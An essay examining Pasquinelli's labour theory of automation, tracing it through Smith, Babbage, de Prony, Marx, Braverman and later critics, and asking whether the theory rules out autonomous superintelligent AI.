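# The Labour Theory of Automation and Intelligence as a Social Division of Labour

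## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The labour theory of automation is the thesis that the design of machines comes from an existing division of labour. People split a job into steps and learn to coordinate them before someone builds a machine that takes over the arrangement. Charles Babbage and Karl Marx worked with versions of this idea in the nineteenth century. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli gave the theory its present name and extended it to artificial intelligence.

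Pasquinelli argues that AI takes its inner form from the way people work and live together. He contrasts this with what he calls the dominant view, in which AI is a quest to "solve intelligence", either by finding the hidden logic of the mind or by copying the workings of the brain. One of his examples is the self-driving car. A driver on a busy road makes one small decision after another, some under traffic law and some under unwritten local custom. Engineers fit an artificial neural network (a large web of simple calculations, with a name borrowed from biology) to link what the cameras pick up with steering, accelerating and braking. On Pasquinelli's account, they have captured a skill that drivers hold in common rather than rebuilt anything inside the driver's skull, and this was possible only because driving already had a logic of its own.

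In an interview with Shane Anderson about the book (*What is AI?*, 2024), Pasquinelli gave the theory in two parts: all labour passes knowledge into machines, and the division of labour influences how the machines turn out. Few people would dispute that AI draws on the knowledge of many people. The claim he calls "more radical" is that this social intelligence shapes the design of the algorithms from within.

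The description of *The Eye of the Master* (2023) on Pasquinelli's website goes further and calls the idea that AI may one day become autonomous "pure fantasy". The wording is probably the publisher's, since the same passage appears under the heading "From the publisher" on the London Review Bookshop's page for the book. But Pasquinelli takes a similar position in the book's introduction. He writes of the "folklore" of machines reaching superhuman intelligence, complains that people who tell such stories never specify which algorithms would do it, and adds that AI will always need workers to produce its data and maintain it.

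The question is whether the claim about what machines can never become follows from Pasquinelli's theory of where they come from. Someone could accept Pasquinelli's history and still expect an AI system that outthinks people and acts on its own, or could take the history as proof that no such system is possible. To decide between these views, it helps to have a few of Marx's terms, a rough picture of machine learning, and a more careful use of the word "autonomous".

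### Living labour, dead labour and the division of labour

Living labour is work that people are doing now, while dead labour is past work stored in machines, materials or data. When a spinner spins flax, the spinning is living labour. The spindle and the flax are dead labour because they were produced by the earlier work of a toolmaker and a farmer.

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx describes dead labour, the stored work of the past, as inert. Iron rusts, wood rots, and yarn that nobody weaves is wasted cotton. Living labour has to take hold of these things and "rouse them from their death-sleep". But in the later chapter on machinery, he writes that the factory worker has to follow the movements of the machine, which confronts him as dead labour that dominates living labour and pumps it dry. Marx saw no contradiction, because he thought the power over the worker belongs to capital and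 takes the form of the machine. Applied to AI, the first description suggests that a system is useless without people, while the second suggests that it may end up ruling the people whose past work it stores.

The terms carry over to AI fairly easily. Pasquinelli's lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025) lists the parts of a present-day AI system: a worldwide mass of users and microworkers (people paid small sums for small online tasks, such as labelling pictures), a digital network, a data centre, a large model, and the vast dataset behind it. Only the users and microworkers are living labour; the rest is dead labour, although keeping it running takes further living labour.

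Division of labour means splitting a job among several people. In Marx's example of an old envelope workshop, one worker folded the paper, another applied the gum, a third turned over the flap, and a fourth embossed the emblem. Later, a single machine did all these steps and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour.

The steps that the machine took over were also an arrangement among people, because somebody had decided who did what, under whose orders and at what wage. As Babbage pointed out, an employer who split the work finely enough could pay for exactly the skill each step required. A machine that performs the same steps has that arrangement built into its parts. This is one reason Marx thought that machines embody social relations. He compares the tools of past ages to fossil bones, because a historian can tell from tools how people worked and under what conditions, much as a naturalist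 can tell from bones what an extinct animal was like. The other reason is that a factory machine sets the worker's pace for the benefit of its owner, whereas a craftsman uses a tool at his own pace.

Marx also held a labour theory of value, which is easily confused with the labour theory of automation because the names are similar. It says that the value of commodities comes from socially necessary human labour time, meaning the time it takes to make them under the normal conditions of a given society. This is a claim about economics, not the design of machines, so an engineer could agree that the envelope machine copies the envelope workshop and still reject Marx's account of prices and profits.

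### How developers make a model and an agent

An essay for the Gwangju Biennale, a South Korean art exhibition, compares machine learning to looking through an instrument. The training data are the object being observed, the learning algorithm is the instrument, and the statistical model is the resulting picture.

Take a model that produces text. The training data are a huge collection of writing. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, the concluding chapter of his book, puts the number for a large model such as GPT at more than a trillion. Write x for a stretch of text, w for a word that might come next and θ for all the parameters together. The model then gives a probability p(w | x, θ) for every possible w. At the start the parameters are random and so are the guesses.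 The learning algorithm checks the guesses against the word that the human author in fact wrote, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. After enough repetitions the model predicts human writing well, and developers can use it to generate new text one word at a time. (In practice the units are fragments of words, or tokens, but nothing here depends on that.)

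Pasquinelli compares this process to the way industrial machines took shape, through routine tasks and trial-and-error adjustment. He is especially interested in foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many different tasks. A single model may translate a letter, describe a photograph and write a computer program.

After training a model on prediction, developers train it further by reward. The model attempts a task, and a person or an automatic check scores the attempt. If the task is to write a program, the check may be whether the program runs correctly. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. While the target in prediction is something a person has already written, the target here is a score, which the model may reach by a method that appears nowhere in the training data. People still choose the tasks and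 decide what counts as success.

An agent is a model run in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as a web search or a command to run some code. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, and the model produces the next instruction. The loop can go on for thousands of steps. A person may set the goal at the start and see nothing more until the end.

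### Superintelligence and the senses of "autonomous"

Superintelligence here means a system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive domains, including science, strategy, persuasion and engineering. A program that is unbeatable at only one task does not qualify. This definition is based on performance and is close to one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar. Pasquinelli names Bostrom among the people whose warnings he rejects.

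In December 2026, AI is well ahead of the best people in some fields and unreliable in others. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the longest tasks that models can complete at least half the time. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and has found that this length is growing fast.

Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from what it can do. Chess programs beat every human player, yet hardly anyone thinks they feel anything, while a mouse very probably feels things but isn't superintelligent. The publisher's description of *The Eye of the Master* conflates the two questions by adding "or 'sentient'" in brackets after "autonomous", with a reference to LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers declared sentient in 2022. The engineer may well have been wrong, but we could infer very little from that about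 what later systems can do.

"Autonomous" is more ambiguous, because people use it for at least three things besides sentience. Operational autonomy is the ability to pursue goals over long tasks without human direction at each step. Independence of origin would mean that a system did not get its design and abilities from human work. Independence of upkeep would mean that it could keep running without human work to supply and repair it.

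Something can have operational autonomy without being independent in its origin or upkeep. A ship's captain learned the trade from other sailors and relies every day on shipyards, engineers and cooks, but still sets the course. Conversely, a solar-powered garden lamp will run for years with nobody tending it, but it has no goals. People disagree about whether a machine could ever have the captain's kind of autonomy, and pointing out that people built it and keep it running does not settle the question.

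Marx was already careful about this. He calls machinery automatic once it carries out all the movements needed to work up the raw material without human help, "needing only attendance" from the worker. A self-acting mill of that kind does its work alone and depends on people for its upkeep, and Marx saw no difficulty in saying both. (It has no goals, so it falls well short of operational autonomy in the full sense.)

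When Pasquinelli says in the 2025 lecture that automation is "never autonomous", he means that AI models depend on living labour for their upkeep, because they need a continual supply of fresh data from a changing society. The publisher's description is more about where algorithms come from. It says that they have always imitated social relations, so their purpose "remains blind automation". Both statements may be right in the sense intended, but as they stand, they don't establish whether an AI agent could run a company for a year without instructions.

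### Two claims and four routes

The labour theory of automation can be read in two ways on superintelligence. The exclusion claim is that the theory shows an autonomous superintelligent agent to be impossible. The redescription claim is that the theory allows such an agent and describes it as alienated social labour, meaning something people have made together that now confronts them as an independent and hostile power.

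"Autonomous" means operational autonomy in both. If it meant independence of origin, the exclusion claim would be trivially true, since nobody doubts that people make AI systems and supply their data. It also wouldn't address worries about superintelligence, which are about what such a system would do.

Marx's writing gives some support to the second reading. In a passage from the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, reproduced by MR Online (2019), he writes that the machine has taken over the worker's skill and strength and has "a soul of its own" in the mechanical laws acting through it. Science no longer exists in the worker's mind but acts on him through the machine "as an alien power". Marx sets no limit here on how great that power may become. But he was writing about steam-driven factories, and the machines he describes have no goals. The passage is consistent with the redescription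 claim but does not establish it.

The exclusion claim needs more support. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli defines a theory of automation as a causal model of how automation develops and why it takes one form rather than another. Deriving a limit on what machines can do from such a model requires a further premise. There are four candidates, and any one of them would be enough if it were true.

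- The data route: a model learns from work that people have already done, so it can rearrange that work but cannot go far beyond it.
- The social route: intelligence belongs to people who live and work together, so a machine cannot have it on its own account.
- The upkeep route: AI will always need people to provide its data, equipment, power and repairs, so it can never act independently of them.
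- The value route: workers add new value to a product while machines only pass on the value they already have, as Marx argues in *Capital*, so machines that replaced all human work would undercut the economy that produces them.

The data route and the social route concern superintelligence, or how capable a machine can be. The upkeep route concerns autonomy, and someone who takes it can grant the machine any level of intelligence. The value route concerns the economy around the machine, and it needs the labour theory of value as well as the labour theory of automation.

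## The labour theory of automation from Babbage to Marx

According to the labour theory of automation, if workers had divided a job differently, the machine that took it over would have been different too. Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini (2024) write in *AI at Work* that the division of labour shapes the "inner design" of technology.

The interesting claim is that a machine's design depended on how people had divided the work. We learn little from the fact that the work came first, since nearly every machine replaces some older way of working. The claim about design would be false of a machine that did a job nobody had ever divided, or of one whose inventor started from the physics of the material and ignored how people handled it.

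None of this depends on Marx's labour theory of value. Babbage's version of the argument refers to skills, tools and wages but never to where value comes from.

### Smith, Hegel and Babbage

Adam Smith gave an early version of the theory in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he wrote that the invention of labour-saving machines "seems to have been originally owing to the division of labour". Pasquinelli and colleagues take him to mean that inventors mostly imitate how tasks are organised in the workplace. But Smith's own reason was that people whose attention is on one simple task all day are likely to think of an easier way to do it. On that account, the division of labour can prompt an invention without being the model for it. In the same chapter, Smith credits other improvements to professional machine makers and to "philosophers", by which he meant people who observe and think for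 a living.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who discussed Smith in his lectures at Jena in 1805–06, came closer to the blueprint idea. He used the term "abstract labour" for work that the division of labour has made simple and uniform. In Pasquinelli's account, Hegel saw the machine as this abstract labour in material form. Marx instead used the term for work counted purely as a quantity that makes up value, whether the worker is weaving or digging. Marxists have since disagreed over which kind of abstraction explains machines, the division of work or the form of value, and Pasquinelli wants to reconcile the two camps.

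Babbage, an English mathematician, turned Smith's remark into a system. His 1832 book lists the advantages that earlier writers had claimed for dividing work, such as shorter training and less time lost in changing tools. The last is that dividing a job gives people ideas for tools and machines to do each part of it. His example is cutting metal on a lathe. There is one best angle for the cutting tool, and an intelligent worker who does only this job will think of fixing the tool at that angle. The tool also has to move slowly along the metal, which suggests using a screw. Combining these two ideas gives the sliding rest, which holds and guides the tool in place of the worker's hand. Once every step in a manufacture has a simple tool of this kind, Babbage says, the union of all the tools under one source of power "constitutes a machine".

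Babbage also thought that workers were often the best people to improve their own tools, but that combining the tools into one machine took "far other habits", including a wide knowledge of machinery and the ability to make mechanical drawings. He suspected that a lack of people with these skills had helped to ruin many early manufactures. So even in his account, the division of labour produced only the parts of a machine, which someone with an engineer's training had to combine.

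### How de Prony manufactured logarithms

The theory fits calculation better than almost anything else. After the Revolution, the French government adopted decimal measures and wanted a huge new set of mathematical tables for them, including the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 200,000. The mathematician Gaspard de Prony took the job but soon realised he wouldn't live to finish it, even with three or four able colleagues. According to an anecdote that Babbage reprints, de Prony then happened on Smith's book in a bookseller's shop, opened it at the chapter on pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms like pins.

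He organised the work in three tiers. At the top, five or six of the best mathematicians in France looked for formulas that many people could turn into numbers at the same time, and did almost no arithmetic themselves. Below them, seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics converted the formulas into starting numbers, handed these out and checked what came back. At the bottom, sixty to eighty people added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than the rest. Two workshops did all the calculations separately as a check on each other. The finished tables filled seventeen large volumes.

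People who could only add and subtract were able to do this because of the method of differences. Take the formula x² + x + 41. Subtract each value from the next one to get the first differences, then do the same with the first differences to get the second differences:

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
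| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 raises the formula's value by 2x + 2, and this amount grows by 2 at every step. So you can extend the table by addition alone. Adding 2 to the latest first difference, 8, gives 10, and adding 10 to 61 gives 71, which equals 5² + 5 + 41. The next step gives 12 and 83. Someone who starts with the numbers 41, 2 and 2 can keep extending the table for as long as they like without multiplying anything or knowing that there is a formula.

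The same method works for any polynomial, meaning a sum of powers of x with fixed multipliers. If the highest power is n, the nth difference is constant and each new value takes n additions. A polynomial also approximates logarithms closely enough over a short stretch, so the middle tier could supply new starting numbers for each stretch and leave the additions to the bottom tier.

To show that a machine could do the adding, Babbage asks his readers to imagine three clocks, A, B and C. Each has one hand, and a string that makes the clock strike the number the hand points to. Each stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one, and each stroke of B does the same to A's. For the formula above, A starts at 41 and the other two at 2. When the strings are pulled in turn, A strikes 41, B strikes twice and moves A to 43, and C strikes twice and moves B to 4. A strikes 43 in the next round and 47 in the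 one after. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to calculate this way with geared wheels, and he expected such a machine to replace everyone in de Prony's bottom tier.

De Prony's workshop is close to a perfect case for the theory. The division of labour came before the machine, Babbage had studied it, and his engine was to do the same additions as the workers. But this division of labour was designed by de Prony, a mathematician, rather than developed by the workers themselves. He was already teaching the method of differences at the École polytechnique when he picked up Smith's book. Without that mathematics, nobody could have reduced the calculation of a logarithm to additions. Pasquinelli writes that the "spontaneous intelligence" of people working together gives automation its form, but here mathematics shaped the division of labour, which then shaped the machine.

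### The Babbage principle

Babbage thought Smith and others had missed the main reason dividing work makes it cheaper. Suppose a job takes ten hours. One of those hours needs a skilled worker at 6 pence an hour, while anybody could do the other nine for a penny an hour. One person doing the whole job must be skilled, so it costs 60 pence. Splitting the job cuts the cost to 6 + 9 = 15 pence, even though nobody works any faster. In general, if task i takes hᵢ hours at a wage of wᵢ, the undivided job costs the highest wage times the total hours, while the divided job costs the sum of wᵢhᵢ over all tasks.

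Babbage's real example was a pound of pins, which took four men, four women and two children about 7.7 hours of combined work and cost a little under 13 pence in wages. Their daily pay ranged from 4½ pence for a boy who helped make the heads to 72 pence for the man who whitened the pins. If the whitener had made the whole pound at the same speed, the wages would have been about 46 pence. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, Babbage applied the same reasoning to mental work, arguing that nobody should pay an accomplished mathematician to do sums.

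The Babbage principle is about the price of labour, while the labour theory of automation is about the form of machines. Either could be true without the other, but they are connected in practice because an employer who has split a job into tasks and priced each one can also see how much a machine for that task would save.

The American Marxist Harry Braverman gave the principle its name and, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), suggested that it might be called "the general law of the capitalist division of labor". He cites an account of American meatpacking in which removing and handling the hide alone was split into nine positions at eight rates of pay. A man paid 20 cents pulled off the tail, while two others, paid 40 and 50 cents, used their knives on different parts of the skin. Defenders said such arrangements saved scarce skills for the work that needed them. Braverman replied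 that employers were destroying all-round skills and creating a mass of people who had only simple labour to sell.

He saw the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who developed "scientific management" from the 1880s, as Babbage's heir. Taylor wanted managers to collect the workers' knowledge, do all the planning, and tell each worker exactly how to perform each task. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* places Babbage, Marx and Taylor in a single line of thinkers who held that the division of labour came before machinery and provided its basis.

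Braverman is a less straightforward supporter of the labour theory of automation than he sounds here or in Pasquinelli's account. He says that Taylorism belongs to the history of management and played only a minor role in the development of technology. Much of his evidence is about how employers reorganise work, and showing that the reorganised work then determined the design of the machines requires further evidence.

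Braverman's critics complained that he left out workers' resistance and made the loss of skill look uniform. Bob Carter, in *Defending Marx and Braverman*, answers that Braverman was describing a tendency, which workers and circumstances can hold back, and knew that employers achieved full control only unevenly. That seems a fair defence, but we can't predict from such a tendency how a particular machine will be designed.

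### Marx's two roads to machinery

Marx adopted Babbage's definition of the machine and much of his explanation. In the *Grundrisse* (1993 edition), he says that machinery arose mostly through the division of labour. Dividing the work makes each worker's operations more and more mechanical, until "at a certain point a mechanism can step into their places". This requires no new law of nature, because the work has become so regular that a device can repeat it.

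In the same passage Marx describes another way machinery arises, in which people analyse mechanical and chemical laws and build machines by applying them. He thought this happened only once large industry was highly developed, the sciences served capital, and powerful machines already existed. "Invention then becomes a business", he writes. He was clear that most machinery had not arisen in this way. But he wrote this in the 1850s, and the conditions he lists have since become normal. Pasquinelli himself cites the economist Ernest Mandel's observation that in the twentieth century invention became a systematically organised capitalist business. If so, by Marx's own reasoning, far more machinery should now come from applying science than did then.

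A few years later Marx restricted the theory further. In *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* he writes that machinery "by no means always arises from manufacture", his word for workshops that divide hand labour among many people. His main exceptions are spinning and weaving. A spinner drove the wheel by foot and drew out and twisted the fibre by hand. The spinning machine took over the hand work, which nobody had first divided any further. Marx adds that the transformation of industry began with machines of this sort, so on his account the machine that started the industrial revolution did not come out of a workshop's division of labour.

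The spinning machine did copy what spinners did, as a supporter of the theory could point out, but it copied the skill of a single craft worker. This defence reduces the theory to the claim that machines imitate human work, which is more plausible but much less informative.

In *Capital*, Marx explains how machines move away from the work they first copied. A workshop has to fit each step to the people who carry it out. Early machine systems borrowed the workshop's steps, but engineers then began to study the process "objectively", without asking how human hands would do it, and used mechanics and chemistry to solve each part. Machines were also free of the body's limits. People in Germany had tried and failed to make one spinner work two wheels, and Marx jokes that spinners who could manage two threads at once were about as rare as people with two heads. The spinning jenny, by contrast,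 had 12 to 18 spindles from the start.

This matters for superintelligence because, if Marx is right, engineers often begin designing a machine from the human division of labour but can later depart from it. A machine that starts as a copy of human work may end up doing that work on a scale, and by methods, that no group of workers ever managed. A model trained on human writing might be confined to the limits of the human work it learns from, because of the way it learns, but Marx's history of machinery contains no general rule that machines must be.

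### Four kinds of automation theory

In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli treats the labour theory as one of four kinds of theory about automation:

| Theory | What it uses to explain automation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Conflict between social groups | Employers bring in machines to break strikes |
| Labour | The existing division of work | Babbage builds de Prony's additions into an engine |
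| Metric | Ways of measuring work | A stricter organisation of time calls for more exact clocks |
| Value | The pursuit of profit | Mill owners choose steam over water power |

These theories mostly answer different questions. Standpoint theories help explain when and where employers automate. Marx remarked that one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 as weapons against working-class revolt, and Pasquinelli says that employers tend to automate where labour is expensive and resists most. Value theories explain which machines stay in use. Pasquinelli cites an account in which British mill owners adopted steam power, though it was neither cheaper nor more productive than water power, because it let them move their factories close to towns and impose a regular working day. This explanation need not cover how anyone came to design the steam engine.

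(The names are a trap here, because a value theory of automation is not the same as the labour theory of value. Some people who hold the former are Marxists and hold the latter too. Others follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter and think that technology develops by its own logic before businesses pick the inventions that suit them.)

Metric theories overlap most with the labour theory. Once an employer has divided a job, each task has its own time and wage, so the division of labour is also a way of measuring work. Pasquinelli thinks that measurement techniques then influence the design of new machines. He also says that the four kinds of theory are entangled and that nobody has yet combined them into one. This is sensible, but it means that the labour theory alone can't predict which machines people will build, let alone which machines they could never build.

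### Did the division of labour design the computer?

Pasquinelli says in a footnote that, for lack of space, he leaves out theories in which the state is a main driver of innovation. This is a serious omission for the history of computing. In *The Labor Theory of AI*, a review of Pasquinelli's book for the New York Review of Books, Ben Tarnoff (2025) argues that the computer came from the military, not the factory.

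Babbage never completed his engines. He assembled one working section of the Difference Engine, about a ninth of the whole by his own estimate, and the British government withdrew its support in 1842. The Analytical Engine, which would have been a general-purpose programmable computer, was even harder to build. Tarnoff points out that neither machine worked as designed, so neither gave factory owners the power it might have. Automatic computing became practical only in the 1940s, thanks to binary numbers, electronics and wartime budgets. Its funders wanted to crack codes, aim artillery and do the mathematics for the hydrogen bomb, and companies found commercial uses afterwards.

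Tarnoff's objection is strongest against a popular version of the theory that makes a claim about motives. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), for example, opens by claiming that the first computers "were designed with labor discipline in mind". There is some evidence for this in Babbage's case. He praised machinery as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents", and the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, whom the article cites, traces his methods of control to the management of enslaved people on plantations. But the engineers of the 1940s had their own reasons for building computers, and Babbage's motives are very weak evidence of theirs.

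The best reply is to drop the theory's claim about motives and keep its claim about design. Governments funded this work from the start. The French state ordered de Prony's tables, and the British state paid Babbage partly because its navy used such tables to navigate. Military demand can explain who paid for a computer and when, while the division of labour explains why it works as it does. In the 1940s "computer" was still a job title. The US Army employed teams of people, many of them women, to calculate artillery tables step by step, and it commissioned ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to do those calculations faster. When Alan Turing explained digital computers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he compared them to a human computer following fixed rules. One of Tarnoff's examples, the aiming of artillery, therefore fits the theory rather well.

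The reply works for programs, which are lists of simple steps like those de Prony gave to his bottom tier of workers. It works less well for the machine that runs them, because binary arithmetic and the electronic valve came from mathematics and physics rather than from observing a workshop. Marx considered inventions of that kind the exception.

The theory also risks being too easy to confirm, because every procedure has steps, and any set of steps looks a little like the division of work in a workshop. Pasquinelli even writes that "All knowledge is a division of labour at large". If that were the definition, no machine could count against the theory, because every machine contains some knowledge. The theory can be tested only if "division of labour" means an arrangement among people that existed before the machine.

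Pasquinelli and colleagues cite Conway's principle as a related idea. It is a rule of thumb in software engineering that a system's structure copies the lines of communication in the organisation that designs it. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but Conway's principle is about the people who build the software, not the workers whose tasks it automates. A payroll program may have three parts because three teams wrote it, regardless of how the payroll clerks used to divide their work.

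Tarnoff also argues, in a complaint that is harder to answer, that Pasquinelli would have to look closely at how computers changed work in the twentieth century to show that Babbage matters for later computing. Instead, the book jumps from Victorian factories to mid-twentieth-century American AI researchers. New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* accepts the link between Babbage's engines and the division of labour as well known, but calls the book "barely a history". Marc Kohlbry, reviewing the book for *Critical Inquiry*, found it not "ultimately interested" in how AI might be modelled on labour or management. Pasquinelli, in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, rejected this as a "blatant political reversal" of his aims.

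The jump matters because the later researchers worked differently from Babbage. De Prony's staff and the Difference Engine both followed steps written out in advance, whereas a neural network learns from examples without being given the steps. Extending the theory to modern AI therefore requires showing that a division of labour can enter a machine through its data.

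## The general intellect and the collective worker

De Prony's additions and the folding of envelopes are single jobs, but Marx suggested in the *Grundrisse* that machinery also stores the knowledge of a whole society. He called this knowledge the "general intellect", using the English phrase. Marxists who write about AI often return to the phrase because a model trained on a large part of what people have written looks a lot like what he had in mind.

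Marx used the phrase "general intellect" only once in these notebooks. Readers know the surrounding pages as the "Fragment on Machines", a title that the Italian editor Raniero Panzieri gave them in 1964. Marx never published the notebooks, which first came out in Moscow in 1939 and had no complete English translation until 1973.

### The argument of the Fragment

Marx's *Fragment on Machines* (2019 edition) is mainly about fixed capital, meaning machines, buildings and other durable equipment, rather than the general intellect, as the article *Marx against Marx* argues. Marx writes that people, not nature, build locomotives and telegraphs, and he calls these things "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". A locomotive embodies what engineers have learned about steam and iron, and the driver needs to know very little of it. The owner gets most of this knowledge free, since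 it comes from the general progress of society. It then looks like a property of the owner's capital, although other people worked it out. For Marx, the growth of fixed capital shows how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production".

As production is mechanised, direct labour matters less. Suppose ten weavers make 100 metres of cloth a day by hand, and later one person minding power looms makes 1,000. The labour needed per metre falls from a tenth of a day to a thousandth, and the amount of cloth now depends mainly on the looms and the science behind them. Marx says that direct labour is still indispensable but subordinate, and that the worker "steps to the side of the production process" to act as its watchman and regulator.

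Marx then concludes that labour time must fail as a measure of wealth. Employers still count in hours because their profit comes from the unpaid part of the working day, but they keep cutting the hours each product takes. Marx therefore calls capital a "moving contradiction" and predicts that production based on exchange value "breaks down". This argument is different from his better-known one about the falling rate of profit. After the breakdown, society would count its wealth in free time. People could spend that time on the arts and sciences, and they would return to work more capable.

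### From Thompson to the collective worker

Marx didn't say where he had found the phrase "general intellect". The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno, in *General intellect* (2001), guessed that it echoed Rousseau's "general will" or Aristotle's impersonal active mind. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli, 2019) found a more likely source in an 1824 book on the distribution of wealth by the utopian socialist William Thompson. Thompson argued that knowledge could become "an instrument, capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it". He wrote that factories turned workers into "drilled automata" and kept them ignorant of how the machines worked, which made it easier to take the fruits of their labour. He was still hopeful, because knowledge, unlike goods, multiplies as people share it.

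There is good evidence that Marx knew this argument, since he quotes the remark about detachable knowledge in a footnote to *Capital*. The evidence for where he got the phrase "general intellect" is weaker. Campaigners for public education in the 1820s spoke of a "March of Intellect", and in 1828 *The London Magazine* wrote that cheaper ways of teaching people to read had stimulated the "general intellect of this country", so Marx could have picked up the phrase from many sources.

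The phrase "general intellect" also changed meaning between Thompson and Marx. For Thompson and the magazine, it meant something in people's heads. Thompson complained that men stunted it in the whole community by keeping their knowledge from women. Marx used the phrase for knowledge that had become a force of production, above all in machinery.

Pasquinelli's other source is Thomas Hodgskin, who helped found the London Mechanics' Institute, a college for working people. In *Popular Political Economy* (1827), Hodgskin argued that observing and thinking are labour too, and that nobody could invent machines without this "mental labour". He regarded fixed capital as the stored skill of past workers. According to Pasquinelli, Marx uses the Fragment to test Thompson and Hodgskin's shared hope that the growth of knowledge would weaken the power of capital.

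By the time of *Capital*, Marx had replaced the general intellect with the collective worker (*Gesamtarbeiter*), the cooperating body of workers taken as one productive unit. In Marx's example of a type foundry, a founder casts 2,000 pieces of type an hour, a breaker breaks up 4,000 and a rubber polishes 8,000, so the workshop needs four founders and two breakers for every rubber to keep everyone busy. At each opening of a glass furnace, five people with different jobs make bottles together, and if one is missing, the other four can't carry on. Marx calls the group "a single working organism". Together, its members have all the strength, skill and attention the work requires, which none of them has alone.

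The individual worker loses by this. An independent craftsman has to use knowledge, judgement and will, but in a divided workshop only the workshop as a whole needs them. What the workers lose, Marx writes, "is concentrated in the capital that employs them". He attached the footnote quoting Thompson to this passage.

Marx left no explanation of the change, so Pasquinelli infers one. He thinks Marx saw talk of mental labour as a cult of the gifted toolmaker or engineer, and didn't want to set skilled artisans above the rest of the working class. Knowledge was also an awkward cause for a workers' party, since campaigns for education appeal to the whole country rather than to one class. Marx had also long opposed Hegel's idea that mind drives history, and he wanted to explain knowledge by labour instead of the other way round. Babbage gave him a way to do this, because Marx could locate the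 intelligence of a workshop in its division of labour, which anyone could observe.

This is plausible, but if Marx did reason this way, he was unfair to Hodgskin, who said that almost everyone does both mental and bodily labour. Pasquinelli also calls the collective worker "the true political inventor of technology", which is more than Marx claims in this chapter. The way the founders make type and the glassblowers make bottles may give an engineer the plan for a machine, but Marx does not say that these workers invent it.

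### Heinrich's objection

Michael Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, has a simpler explanation, that Marx dropped the argument because he realised it was wrong. Heinrich argues in *The 'Fragment on Machines'* (2013) that Marx had not yet clearly separated concrete labour from abstract labour when he wrote the argument. Concrete labour is a particular activity, such as weaving, that produces useful things. Abstract labour is the same work counted purely as a quantity, and only abstract labour makes up value. Marx first made the distinction clear in 1859.

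The word "wealth" in the Fragment is ambiguous unless useful things are distinguished from value. If it means useful things, direct labour was never the one great source of wealth, because fertile soil and good tools always contributed too. If it means value, the cloth from the power looms still contains the minder's thousandth of a day and a small share of the labour of building the looms. Labour time still measures the cloth's whole value, even if the minder's part shrinks to almost nothing.

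Heinrich also thinks that Marx was too quick to assume that machines would go on replacing labour without limit. A machine that wears out after 10,000 pieces passes on a ten-thousandth of its value to each piece. If this is more than the wages saved on that piece, a capitalist has no reason to use the machine, however much labour it would spare. Even if labour time did stop working as a measure, Heinrich sees no reason why capitalism would collapse. He thinks Marx drew that conclusion because of when he was writing. A world economic crisis had begun in 1857, and Marx expected a revolution and feared that his book would come too late for it. The crisis was soon over, and capitalism came out of it stronger.

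In *Capital*, Marx dealt with the "moving contradiction" through the idea of relative surplus value. If a worker produces the value of their wage in five hours of a ten-hour day, the other five hours are surplus, which goes to the employer. If better machinery then halves the labour needed to make the goods that workers live on, and wages fall in proportion, two and a half hours will cover the wage and the surplus will rise to seven and a half. Goods become cheaper, and the employer's share grows without a longer working day. An employer who cares only about profit therefore has good reason to keep reducing the labour in each product, and the process need not break down.

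This is a convincing reading of Marx. It shows that the Fragment conflicts with *Capital*, but not that *Capital* is right, and someone who rejects the labour theory of value altogether has no need to prefer the later book. Other Marxists stress what the two texts have in common, as does *Appropriation of Digital Machines and Appropriation of Fixed Capital* (2024). Heinrich rejects the Fragment's prediction that the accumulation of knowledge will bring capitalism down, but he keeps much of the rest. In *Capital*, too, the intellectual side of production becomes separate from the workers and confronts them as somebody else's property, and each machine operator's skill is tiny beside the science built into the machinery.

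Marx held in both texts that the knowledge of many people can build up in machines and become a power over those people. This claim survives, and it is the one that bears on AI.

*On the Commodification of Labor Power* (Cheng, 2026), a Chinese article from May, defends the later Marx in much the same way. Cheng criticises the view that knowledge has replaced labour as the source of value in the age of AI, arguing that knowledge can play a growing role in creating value without being its source. Like any other labour, knowledge work produces useful things as concrete labour and produces value only as abstract labour. Firms that hire knowledge workers make them part of the collective worker and draw surplus value from them. Cheng sees a conflict between knowledge that society produces in common and capital that is private, which public ownership is supposed to resolve by setting the general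 intellect free. This position keeps some of the hope in the Fragment but not its theory of collapse. But the argument about value depends on Marx's definitions, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept them.

### In machines or in people

Virno objected to the Fragment for a different reason. He thought Marx had put the general intellect in the wrong place.

Virno complains that Marx identified the general intellect completely with fixed capital and overlooked how it appears in living labour. He argues that production after the age of the assembly line depends on workers talking to each other and adjusting to what others do, as at Fiat's reorganised car factory at Melfi in southern Italy. He calls these workers "mass intellectuality" and says that they have mental abilities that "cannot be objectified in machinery". These are ordinary abilities, such as language, memory, abstraction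 and the disposition to learn. His model for the general intellect is the speaker rather than the scientist, and he uses the term for the power to think, as opposed to the products of thought, such as a book or a formula.

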